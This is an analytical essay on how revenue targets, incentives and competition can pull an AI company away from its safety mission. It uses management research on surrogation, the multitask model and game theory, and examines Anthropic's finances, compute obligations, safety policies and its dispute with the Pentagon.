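The American sociologist Robert Merton described an early version of the problem in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940). Bureaucracies train officials to follow rules because the rules usually serve some purpose, but in time some officials follow them for their own sake. Merton called this the displacement of goals. In one of his examples, US officials refused citizenship to Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian-born pilot who flew the American explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole, because his time away on Byrd's expedition had interrupted the required five years of continuous residence.

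Accounting researchers study the same error with performance measures. *Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) calls it surrogation, when managers lose sight of the difference between a measure and what it is meant to represent. In the paper's two experiments, people were more prone to surrogation when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategy than when it depended on several.

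People faced with a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. Harris and Tayler (2019) use this idea from psychology to explain how a measure replaces the objective it stands for. In *Don't Let Metrics Undermine Your Business*, they list three conditions: the objective is fairly abstract, the measure is concrete and conspicuous, and the person accepts the substitution, at least subconsciously. AI companies easily meet the first two, because the long-term benefit of humanity is a very abstract objective and revenue is a concrete, highly conspicuous measure.

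A related experiment found that pay had a large effect, though the result is hard to interpret. Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, asked 80 online workers to play the manager of a city's water treatment plant. They chose among nine ways of cutting costs, all of which kept water quality within the acceptable range but could put the very old, the very young and the sick at risk. Half received a fixed sum, and the other half received 20% of whatever they saved. On the nine-point scale, where higher numbers meant more surrogation, the average choice was 4.56 with fixed pay and 6.98 with performance pay, a gap of about one standard deviation. Telling participants that the city council was rigid or flexible made no significant difference.

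But participants on performance pay earned more by choosing a cheaper treatment. They may have understood how that treatment would affect the water and chosen it for the money, so Akinyele's result could reflect the incentive rather than confusion.

The evidence is clearer when pay is not involved. In *Surrogation*, a study of measurement and mental effort, the presence of a measure alone led managers to treat it as the strategy. The study also supports the idea that this substitution, called surrogation, takes less effort than keeping the measure and the strategy separate. In *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, greater brain activity and longer response times were associated with less surrogation. This is only a correlation, and careful people may simply think longer and also be less likely to confuse the measure with the strategy.

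Researchers have also found ways to reduce the effect. In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), Choi, Hecht and Tayler found that managers who helped choose the strategy surrogated less. To their surprise, deliberating about the strategy without choosing it did not help. *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023) found that a more flexible measurement system helped when the business environment was changing quickly and when investing in one thing meant giving up another.

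The finding about choice is a problem for fast-growing companies, because most people at a large AI company arrived after its founders had settled its mission and strategy. If the experiments are a guide, discussing the mission at staff meetings won't do much to keep these employees from treating a stand-in as the goal. But the experiments involved short tasks with little at stake, and nobody knows how strong the effect is among people who have thought about AI risk for years.

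Writers on surrogation often cite Wells Fargo, a bank whose employees opened 3.5 million accounts without customers' consent. The bank's strategy was to build long-term relationships, and it tracked this by counting how many products each customer held. The director of a regulator that fined the bank early on blamed its pay scheme, while employees under investigation cited pressure more often than pay. Harris and Tayler argue that the real source was measurement, because without counting accounts the bank could not have set quotas, pressed employees to meet them or paid bonuses.

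The secret accounts at Wells Fargo depended on the bank counting products per customer, but the count was more a precondition than a cause. A clerk who opens an account in secret knows that the customer didn't ask for it. If anyone at the bank mistook the count for customer loyalty, it was more likely an executive who saw the number rise.

In a Quartz article on companies that pushed their staff to use as much AI as possible, Lopopolo (2026) applies the term surrogation to Meta, where internal leaderboards ranked employees by the number of AI tokens they used. An engineer who runs AI agents in circles or asks a model what to have for lunch, just to climb the ranking, isn't mistaking the ranking for useful work. The managers who read it are more likely to make that mistake, because they wanted to know whether AI was improving the work and the token counts looked like a measure of that. Similarly,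 an AI company's directors may not know which contracts only pad the revenue figures, though its salespeople probably do.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a deeper change in *Value Capture* (2024). A person or group with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and the simplified version replaces the original values. For example, someone buys a step counter to get healthier and ends up caring about steps. Surrogation is a mistake about what a measure represents, so pointing out the mistake can correct it. Value capture changes what people want, so they may agree that steps aren't health and still keep counting.

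Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, agrees that something is going wrong but objects that Nguyen hasn't shown what. A distorted proxy may still be worth using when the real goal is too complicated to measure. Neth uses a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell to examine when maximizing a proxy leads to worse outcomes. In the model, the goal depends on several features of the world, the proxy depends on only some of them, and resources are limited. As long as an omitted feature is above its minimum, moving resources away from it can raise the proxy, so maximizing the proxy leaves every omitted feature at its minimum.

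Maximizing a proxy can leave someone better off than they started, even when it drives the rest of the goal to zero. In Neth's example, the goal is happiness plus beauty, x + y, and the proxy is x alone. Neither can go below zero, and resources limit them to combinations where 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. Maximizing the proxy always leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. For someone who started with 3 of each, the total falls from 6 to about 4.25, but for someone who started with 2 of each, it rises from 4 to about 4.25. Both could have reached about 6.6 by maximizing x + y.

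Neth's condition for harm, Actual Balance, is that some omitted feature is above its minimum today and any outcome with that feature at its minimum would be worse than the present. Careful safety testing may well be such a feature for an AI company. If so, a company that maximized revenue without limit would eventually do harm, though we can't tell from the theorem how soon.

Neth concludes that value capture is often bad for this reason, and that proxies may be fine if people don't optimise for them too hard. The objection therefore partly supports Nguyen. But it doesn't address Nguyen's worry about who chooses our values, which would apply even to a company that served humanity well if it had let its investors decide its values.

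### Incentive

*On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975), by the management scholar Steven Kerr, collects cases in which a stand-in can displace the goal without anyone confusing the two. Universities hope that professors will teach well but promote them for research. American soldiers in the Second World War had a personal reason to win, because they could go home once the war was won. In Vietnam, soldiers went home after a fixed tour, so they had a reason to avoid danger until then. Kerr attributed such mismatches partly to managers' fascination with simple, objective criteria.

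The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave this idea a mathematical form in 1991, in what is now called the multitask model. In the model, an employee has several tasks, and effort spent on one makes effort on the others harder. The employer can measure only some of the tasks, so a bonus can depend only on those. A higher bonus makes the measured tasks more attractive and increases the pay the employee gives up for each hour spent on the unmeasured ones.

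Suppose an engineer at Tern divides a 40-hour week between product features, which Tern can count, and safety testing, whose quality it can't judge. She cares about safety, and s hours of testing are worth 40s − s² dollars a week to her. The first hour is worth almost $40, and by the twentieth she feels she has done enough. She gets no such satisfaction from product work, but it pays a bonus of b dollars an hour. She therefore chooses s to maximize 40s − s² + b(40 − s), which gives s = 20 − b/2.

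Suppose also that the benefit to the mission equals product hours multiplied by safety hours, because an unsafe model and a useless one both do no good.

| Bonus per product hour | Product hours | Safety hours | Mission value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| $10 | 25 | 15 | 375 |
| $20 | 30 | 10 | 300 |
| $40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

A $20 bonus raises the output Tern measures by half and lowers its mission value by a quarter. The engineer has understood this all along and cares about safety as much as ever.

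Holmström and Milgrom also considered an employee who is equally happy to do either task. Even a tiny bonus for one task then draws all her effort away from the other. If the unmeasured task is essential, the employer does best to offer no bonus, even if it can measure the other task perfectly. They suggested splitting the work, with bonuses for people whose output is easy to measure and salaries for the rest. At Tern, this would mean a separate safety team.

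*Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) cites a study of English hospitals in the 2000s, when the government set targets for emergency department waiting times. Some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to free up staff for the emergency room, the shift of effort that the multitask model predicts. Others made patients wait in queues of ambulances. Official figures showed that 90% of emergency patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed reported being seen within that time.

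Contrary to this prediction, Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2012) found in *Carrots that Look Like Sticks* that paying people by quantity can also raise quality. They argue that workers who are unsure how closely their employer can check their work take the offer of such pay as a sign that it can check well. This effect is less likely to help with safety work at an AI company, where employees know how hard that work is to judge.

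Frontier AI companies pay many of their staff partly in shares, which work like a bonus tied to the company's valuation. An employee with $10 million of shares in a company worth $1.75 trillion, as Anthropic was after its first day of trading, owns 1/175,000 of it. If an extra hour of her product work adds $1,000 to the company's value, her shares gain about half a cent, so they give her hardly any reason to neglect safety work in her day-to-day work.

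But if she has a say in whether to postpone a release, and postponing it would cut the valuation by 5%, the delay would cost her $500,000. Shares are a weak incentive in daily work but a strong one in the few decisions that could move the whole valuation, which are also the decisions where revenue and the mission are most likely to conflict.

Shares give staff a reason to avoid disasters that would ruin the company, and staff who can't sell for several years have a reason to look beyond the next quarter. However, an employee can't lose more than her shares are worth, while the harm to everyone else has no such limit. An employee who has pledged her shares to a charity still wants a high price for the charity's sake, and may feel better about wanting it.

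### Competition

Tern's managers could understand the mission, own no shares and still release the model early. Suppose Tern has one rival, Skua, and each company can be cautious or move fast. The numbers below are each company's rating of how good each outcome is, leaving profit aside, with Tern's score first.

| | Skua is cautious | Skua moves fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Tern is cautious** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
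| **Tern moves fast** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both companies would do better if they were both cautious than if they both moved fast. But if Skua is cautious, Tern gets 4 by moving fast instead of 3, and if Skua moves fast, Tern gets 1 instead of 0. The same is true for Skua, so both move fast and get 1 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a standard example in game theory in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off.

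The 4 is questionable. It means that Tern would rather race ahead of a cautious rival than have both be careful, perhaps because it trusts only itself to lead. A company that believes haste is dangerous might give that outcome a 2. Tern would then prefer caution as long as it expected Skua to be cautious too. If p is the probability that Skua is cautious, caution is worth 3p to Tern and speed is worth 2p + (1 − p), so caution is the better choice when p is above one half. Two well-meaning companies could still end up in a race if each gave the other only a 40% chance of holding back.

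In the version with a 4, a promise by Skua changes nothing, because Tern would take advantage of it. In the version with a 2, convincing evidence that Skua is holding back would be enough for Tern to hold back too. Amodei's call for an industry-wide slowdown makes sense in either version, since both companies prefer shared caution to a race. Outsiders can't see how much a company values being ahead, so they can't easily tell which game it is playing.

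Fear of rivals is also a convenient excuse. A manager who wants to release a model early to earn a bonus can say that a less careful company would otherwise release one first, and usually no one can check whether that is true.

Some evidence from hospitals suggests that competition changes how mission-led organisations behave. In *Hospital Market Structure and the Behavior of Not-for-Profit Hospitals* (2002), the economist Mark Duggan found that non-profit hospitals with many for-profit hospitals nearby responded more strongly to a change in financial incentives than those with few. Differences in their finances didn't explain the gap. Duggan concluded that non-profits imitate for-profit hospitals when they compete with them.

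### Drift without a change of mind

An organisation's priorities can shift even if nobody in it changes their mind. Say Tern has 100 employees, 80 of whom would put the mission ahead of revenue. It then hires 900 more, and because it needs salespeople, lawyers and data centre engineers quickly, only 40% of them share that priority. Even if all the original employees stay, the share who put the mission first falls from 80% to 44%.

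Departures can add to this. The people who object most to a company's direction have the most reason to leave, and when they do, the average view among the remaining staff moves closer to management's. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic over its risks, the company lost one of the people most likely to object to the next risk. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI, which probably made Anthropic more cautious and OpenAI less so.

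Selection can also protect a mission. A company with a reputation for caution attracts cautious applicants, some of whom will accept lower pay to work there. This becomes less reliable once the shares have made early employees rich, because the job then attracts people who want to get rich. Asking long-serving staff whether they have changed wouldn't reveal this drift, because they may not have.

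### How often other organisations drift

Microfinance is one of the best industries for studying how a stand-in becomes the goal. Microfinance lenders make small loans to poor people. Many of these lenders started as charities, and some later became profitable companies. The best-known case is Compartamos, a Mexican lender that began as a non-profit and sold shares to the public in 2007. Muhammad Yunus, who founded Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, sharply criticised Compartamos for making so much profit from the poor.

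In *Microcredit Impacts*, Manuela Angelucci, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2015) later studied a randomised expansion of Compartamos's lending into new areas, at an interest rate of about 110% a year. After an average of 27 months, they found no transformative effect on any of 37 outcomes, including income and well-being, and little sign of harm. Compartamos had clearly become more commercial, but the trial doesn't support the view that it was ruining its borrowers, and it supports the grander claims for microfinance even less.

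Studies of the whole industry have found less drift than the Compartamos story suggests. Most of them use average loan size as a proxy for how poor a lender's customers are, because poorer people tend to borrow less. *Microfinance Mission Drift?* (Roy Mersland and Øystein Strøm, 2010) followed lenders in many countries over 11 years and found that average loan size had not risen across the industry and that lenders had not moved towards richer urban customers. However, higher profits per customer were associated with larger loans, so there was some pressure towards drift.

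*Financial Performance and Outreach* (Robert Cull, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Jonathan Morduch, 2007) compared 124 lenders in 49 countries. Lenders that made smaller loans were on average no less profitable than others of the same type. But among lenders to individuals, the larger ones made bigger loans and lent less often to women.

Loan size is a doubtful proxy for mission drift. A lender's average loan can rise without any drift, either because its poor customers do well and come back for larger loans or because it takes on some richer customers to subsidize the poor ones. A lender could also keep its loans small while treating its borrowers worse.

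Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha (2014) compared 237 American hospitals that had become for-profit with similar hospitals that hadn't. The converted hospitals improved their finances more, but they treated about as many poor patients as before, and their patients were no more likely to die.

These studies are evidence against the idea that commercial pressure always pulls an organisation away from its mission. They are less reassuring about AI companies, for two reasons. Outsiders can count deaths in a hospital and compare them with deaths elsewhere, which makes drift easier to detect and probably discourages it. And few charities or hospitals have grown as fast as Anthropic, so the studies provide little evidence about drift during such rapid growth.

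### Matching the remedy to the route

Most remedies in the management literature are meant to stop people confusing a measure with the goal. Harris and Tayler recommend involving people in choosing the strategy, using several measures and loosening the link between measures and pay. They report that Intermountain Healthcare, an American hospital group that Tayler advised, did all three when it tried to reduce unnecessary treatment for lower back pain. Such pain usually goes away within weeks, so the group tracked whether doctors waited four weeks before ordering scans or anything more invasive. Doctors helped to design the strategy and got no bonus for meeting the target. The group set the target at 80% of patients to remind doctors that some people need treatment at once. The design is sensible, but Harris and Tayler give no figures on whether patients did better.

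Adding measures can backfire when the problem is that people are rewarded for meeting them. Choi and colleagues found less surrogation when pay depended on several measures, but people were still paid according to their scores. If Tern adds a bonus for the number of safety tests completed, its engineer will probably run more tests, but she has a reason to choose quick ones and might spend less time on worries that no test covers. More measures do make gaming harder, which is one reason the law firm Clifford Chance replaced billable hours with seven criteria for bonuses, including integrity and mentoring. But as Neth points out, even a set of proxies can miss something that nobody can measure.

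Fixed salaries would help with incentive, and they would completely solve the problem for Tern's engineer. They wouldn't prevent confusion, since people mistake a measure for the goal even when their pay doesn't depend on it. They also wouldn't stop a race, because an executive on a fixed salary can still be afraid of Skua. Legal duties and trusts that free directors from shareholder pressure wouldn't stop a race either, because the directors would still have to decide what to do about a rival.

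Competition calls for something that binds both companies, such as a law or an agreement that each can check the other is keeping. But this can bring back the problem Merton described, because regulators have to write rules they can enforce, and a company's staff may come to equate passing the required tests with being safe. Tern and Skua would then both slow down to the permitted speed, and fewer people at either company might ask whether it was slow enough.

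Staff who have lost sight of the mission need to be reminded of it, but reminders could also make a race worse. If a team already believes the world depends on Tern, rather than Skua, building the most powerful AI, a reminder may lead it to conclude that Tern can't wait for the safety tests.

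## Revenue as a measure of influence over how AI develops

A team that believes the world depends on its company staying ahead can chase revenue without being greedy or confused. Revenue pays for the models that keep the company ahead, and a company that is ahead may have more say over how AI develops. On this view, revenue is a proxy for influence, and a careful company's influence is good for humanity.

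Anthropic makes this argument in a document it uses to train its models. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, set out the values and behaviour the company wants Claude to have. They call Claude central to Anthropic's commercial success, "which, in turn, is central to our mission", because success pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

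1. To shape how AI develops, a company has to build frontier models.
2. Frontier models require a great deal of capital.
3. Capital on that scale requires revenue.
4. A careful company that succeeds pushes its rivals to be more careful, which Anthropic calls a race to the top.
5. The company will give up revenue when its mission demands it.

Without the last premise, the others would justify almost any amount of revenue, earned in almost any way. The argument also needs all five premises to be true. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the rest, the chance that all five were true would be only about one in three.

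### Why be at the frontier at all?

OpenAI's 2018 charter says that the company "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal with AI's effects on society, and that advocacy alone would not be enough. Askell and colleagues describe Anthropic's position as a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints an exchange in which Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, quoted a blunter comment from Anthropic, that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei conceded that the company could have handled that one better.

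AI companies have good reasons to want a place at the frontier. Researchers can study some dangerous behaviour only in models capable of it, and governments listen to the companies that build the strongest systems. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei gives the example of SB 53, a California law that makes frontier developers publish their safety policies. Anthropic supported the law and, he says, argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. Lawmakers would probably have cared less about the views of a company with no frontier model.

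A frontier model adds to a company's influence, but there are other ways to have influence. Lawmakers wrote SB 53, and independent evaluators, academics and journalists also affect what AI companies do. "You can't do safety from second place" is also an awkward principle for an industry, since only one company can be first at a time.

The harder problem for Anthropic's bet is that even if powerful AI is coming regardless, a strong new competitor can make it come sooner. Suppose the chance of an AI disaster is 20% without Tern, the invented company from earlier sections. Tern's example makes every developer more careful, which cuts the risk by a quarter, to 15%, but its competition also makes everyone hurry. If hurrying raises the 15% risk by a fifth, to 18%, Tern has still made the world safer. An increase of one third would return the risk to 20%, and an increase of half would bring it to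 22.5%, which is worse than if Tern had never existed. Nobody has measured either effect for a real company, and much of the dispute between Anthropic and its critics reflects different guesses about their size.

### Capital, and the revenue that attracts it

The need for capital is the best supported of the five premises. In December 2024, while arguing for a more conventional corporate structure, OpenAI said it had raised about $137 million in cash donations as a non-profit. By 2019 it estimated that building AGI would take on the order of $10 billion, which donors were unlikely to provide, so it turned to investors. It said in the same 2024 account that it once again needed "more capital than we'd imagined". OpenAI now takes in about $10 billion of revenue every quarter and is still raising money.

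Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve its customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models. About four-fifths of the total therefore went on research and development. A company that only wanted to run its existing models could be much smaller.

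How much a company must spend to stay at the frontier depends on how much its rivals spend. If Tern and its rival Skua both double their budgets, neither gains influence over the other, but both build stronger models sooner. Tern's managers would see revenue and spending rise and might conclude that Tern had more say over the future of AI. Revenue is a reasonably good proxy for influence when one company grows alone, but a bad one when the whole industry grows together, as it has since 2023. A company's share of the industry's revenue would be a better measure, though raising that share makes rivals hurry.

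Capital and revenue are also less closely linked than they appear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the prospectus that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, so investors had supplied far more money than the company had used. Revenue mattered largely because it persuaded them to invest, which gives a company a reason to care about how fast its revenue appears to grow as well as how much revenue it has.

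Google DeepMind hardly fits the argument. Alphabet can pay for its research out of advertising, so the laboratory doesn't need to sell its models to stay at the frontier. That might free it from some commercial pressure, but it also makes it dependent on a parent company whose shareholders invested in a search and advertising business.

### How a means becomes an obligation

If revenue is only a means, a company should be able to accept less of it when the mission requires. Amodei described how hard this is in a February 2026 podcast interview. *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he said Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and made things harder for itself by doing more on safety than other companies. He added, "We're trying to keep this 10x revenue curve going." Anthropic had just raised $30 billion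 and reported run-rate revenue of $14 billion.

Amodei was talking about surviving while keeping the company's values, but most companies can survive on much less than tenfold growth every year. Part of the explanation is that Anthropic has to order computing power long before it knows what its customers will buy. Amodei said at a conference in December 2025 that ordering too little could send customers to competitors, while ordering too much could leave Anthropic unable to pay, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). He said the company therefore plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects.

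The amounts have since become very large. Kahn counted at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases in the October prospectus, and as much as $750 billion including deals to lease chips. The amended prospectus of 10 November gives a total of $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, most of it for computing. EconoTimes gives the amounts by date, from which one can work out a yearly average:

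| Period | Obligations | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | about $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $449 billion | about $30 billion |

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, multiplied by four, comes to $67.8 billion. That is slightly less than the obligations for the next twelve months, which don't include employees' pay. Its cash could cover the gap for some time. But to meet the average annual obligations of the following three years out of revenue, Anthropic would have to sell over 70% more than it does now and spend all of that revenue on them.

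Anthropic's customers have committed to pay it far less than it owes. Kahn reports that about 80% of revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, just over 1% of what it has since said it owes. Some customers already have doubts. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40% put their savings from AI at under 10%. An early investor in Anthropic told Axios that companies were realizing how much they spend on Claude.

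Anthropic told investors that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash for these commitments, and that it expected growth to slow.

Two features of such contracts make caution more expensive. First, some require payment even for capacity that Anthropic doesn't use. Suppose Tern would lose $3 billion in sales by holding back a model for two months. If it rents computers by the hour, it also saves the $1.5 billion it would have spent serving those customers, so the delay costs $1.5 billion. If it has signed a contract that charges the same whether or not it uses the computers, the delay costs the full $3 billion, even though an early release is just as dangerous in both cases.

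The other is that fixed costs set a minimum for revenue. Tern did most for its mission when its revenue was $10 billion a year. Once it owes $15 billion a year for computing, it needs at least that much revenue or it will eventually go bankrupt. At $15 billion, its mission value is 3.75 instead of 5. Its managers have to sell more even if they agree with critics that Tern is too big.

Other people also come to depend on the revenue. Epoch AI, a research group, describes a deal in which investors led by funds of the asset manager Apollo committed to lend $34.5 billion to pay for AI chips for Anthropic. A separate company borrows the money, and the lenders expect it to be repaid from Anthropic's payments. If Anthropic fails to pay, the chip designer Broadcom has to step in, up to a limit. The lenders have no stake in Anthropic's mission, and they could rightly object if it stopped paying them,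 even if it did so for the sake of humanity.

Anthropic's computing contracts leave it some room to slow down. It has a large reserve, and it could try to sell spare capacity or renegotiate. If it plans for a low-growth scenario, it can also pause, as long as the pause costs less than the amount by which revenue exceeds that scenario. Directors elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust could decide to accept slower growth, though the company would still owe the payments. But Anthropic had to judge how much growth would be good for humanity when it signed the contracts, in some cases years before it could know what its models would be able to do. That holds even if, as one could argue, the commitments serve the mission because Anthropic would fall behind and lose its influence without the computing power.

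### When profit stood for the goal

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest early backer, once reportedly used profit to define AGI, the goal at the centre of OpenAI's mission. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were to end when OpenAI reached AGI, so the companies needed a way to tell when that had happened. In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that they had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have reached AGI when its systems could generate the maximum total profit to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

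The profit test made some sense for a contract, because profit is much easier to audit than OpenAI's public definition of AGI, which would have been open to dispute. But it could misidentify AGI. A very good advertising system might pass, while a system that could do any job might fail if OpenAI gave its work away. The test also didn't measure whether AGI benefits all of humanity, which is the second half of OpenAI's mission.

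In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms, under which an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models would last until 2032 even if the panel agreed. The announcement didn't mention a profit threshold. The panel replaced a number with human judgement, which is harder to game but also harder to predict. In April 2026 the companies changed the deal again, so that OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until 2030, up to a cap, whatever technical progress it made. This dealt with the measurement problem by making less money depend on whether OpenAI had reached AGI.

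### Is there a race to the top?

According to the "race to the top" argument, one company's revenue can benefit everyone. Amodei argues that Anthropic can raise the bar for the whole industry by "showing how it's possible to build the technology responsibly", and that this works far better from the frontier. If he is right, Anthropic's success also improves other companies' models.

The history of safety policies seems at first to support him. A frontier safety policy is a set of written rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs at given levels of capability. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three link stronger safeguards to tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

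But the companies were also under the same pressure to publish safety policies. The British government asked leading developers for theirs before its AI summit at the start of November 2023. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the next summit, in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to publish their own. The non-profit Model Evaluation and Threat Research, which had advised Anthropic, was urging all developers to adopt such policies. SB 53 has since required large developers in California to publish one.

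Dates alone can't show whether other companies imitated Anthropic or responded to a common pressure, because the summits came soon after Anthropic's policy. The measures companies take at their own expense are better evidence. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protection against biological misuse with its model Claude Opus 4, and in July OpenAI did something similar with its ChatGPT agent. OpenAI may have been imitating Anthropic, but two careful companies might also have acted independently, since their models were reaching similar levels of ability at about the same time. A clearer sign of imitation would be a rival losing business to Anthropic until it adopted a costly safeguard that neither the law nor its own test results called for.

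All of this probably played some part. Anthropic's policy gave governments and rivals a working example, which makes such policies easier to demand and to write. That contribution doesn't obviously require $17 billion of revenue a quarter. Anthropic had very little revenue when it published the policy, which remains the best example of the race to the top.

Competitors can also influence Anthropic. In February 2026 it issued a third version of its policy, which dropped its commitment to slow or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were acceptable. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told Time magazine that such commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. That may well be true, but it means that Anthropic's rivals hadn't matched its hardest promise after more than two years. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the company takes the same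 position on its call to pace the frontier. It will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it will slow down only if the whole industry does.

Anthropic seems to accept that setting an example isn't enough. Its public benefit report (Anthropic, 2026) lists five things that would count as success, one of which is that AI safety becomes "a universal practice backstopped by law". A law would bind even rivals that weren't influenced by Anthropic's conduct or revenue.

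### Do customers pay for safety?

Revenue would be a much better measure if customers bought from a company because its models were safe. A careful company would then grow faster than a careless one, and its growth would be evidence of care. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that the company wants "to make safety something on which AI companies compete" (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*).

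This argument has some merit. A bank that puts an AI model in charge of customers' accounts wants one that follows instructions, doesn't invent facts and is hard to trick. Methods that make a model more honest and easier to control can help with all of these, and the bank can see the results within weeks.

But the bank has much less reason to pay to prevent a rare disaster that would mostly hurt other people. Suppose one of Tern's models carries a 1% chance each year of a disaster that would cost the world $1 trillion. Preventing it would be worth $10 billion a year. A customer that would bear a millionth of the damage would lose $1 million in the disaster, so it should pay up to $10,000 a year to remove the risk, compared with up to $1 million a year to fix a fault that was sure to cost it that much annually. If Tern has 12,000 such customers, they would together pay up to $120 million a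 year, or 1.2% of what prevention is worth. They would likely pay even less, because each would benefit if the others paid.

Insurance usually makes businesses bear some of the cost of rare disasters in advance, but it may not be available for catastrophic AI incidents. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the prospectus as warning that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover such an incident.

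In defending Anthropic's record, Amodei makes the same distinction, probably without meaning to. He lists strong biological safeguards among the things that were "very costly to us commercially". They wouldn't have been costly if customers had paid for them. A company can fairly say that some safety measures sell and others lose money, but revenue can only be a sign of the measures that sell. Measures that lose money are better evidence that a company puts its mission first.

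### The dispute with the Pentagon

In Claude's constitution, Anthropic says it must be willing to give up commercial success when the mission requires it, despite strong incentives not to. The best-known test of this promise is its dispute with the US Department of Defense.

In July 2025 the department gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Early in 2026 the department demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose, and Pete Hegseth, its secretary, gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. Amodei publicly refused. He argued that current AI models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and that the law had not caught up with AI's ability to assemble scattered data into a picture of anyone's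 life.

President Trump then said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The department designated the company a supply-chain risk, which can stop military contractors from using its products in defence work. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the department's classified networks. Altman said the agreement also contained limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

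Anthropic sued in two courts in March because the government had relied on two different laws. Its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, told the California court that the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. That court ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August, according to the investor guide *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The court found that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. In September, however, a divided appeals court in Washington upheld the designation made under the other law. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the ruling still stood.

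The $200 million contract was a small part of what Anthropic had to lose. Even if the government had paid all of it in 2026, it would have been about 0.6% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of the year. The designation was the larger threat because it could drive away other customers. Nolan notes that the company warns in its prospectus of "significant reputational harm" however the case ends, and says that customers may delay purchases, go elsewhere or ask for extra protection in their contracts.

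Revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter, when the dispute broke out, to $11.6 billion in the second. The publicity may have helped, since Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store that weekend. The refusal was still risky, because Amodei couldn't have known how customers would react. A company that cared only about revenue would probably have signed, since the government was one of the few opponents able to do it serious harm.

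The dispute is good evidence that Anthropic will risk revenue over how a customer uses its models. It concerns safety as well as ethics, because one objection was that the models weren't reliable enough to be trusted with weapons. But the dispute didn't require Anthropic to delay a model, train a weaker one or let a rival get ahead in research, and in the same month the company gave up its commitment to slow down unilaterally. A company might well enforce limits on who uses its models and for what, yet find it much harder to stop building them, because a pause would threaten its place at the frontier and therefore its argument for earning revenue.

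The appeals court's reasoning also works against the race to the top. A developer that keeps some control over what its models do can refuse dangerous uses, but the court treated that control as a reason to distrust the developer as a supplier. Other companies that want government business could respond by keeping less control over their own models.

### The break with parts of the safety community

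For most of its history, Anthropic could count on support from people who worry about catastrophic AI risk. Several former employees told Nolan that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough and couldn't be trusted with such a powerful technology. OpenAI was by then making much the same argument about capital and influence that Anthropic makes now. The founders objected to the people who would have to decide when the mission came before the money. In 2026, some of Anthropic's former allies raised the same objection against Anthropic.

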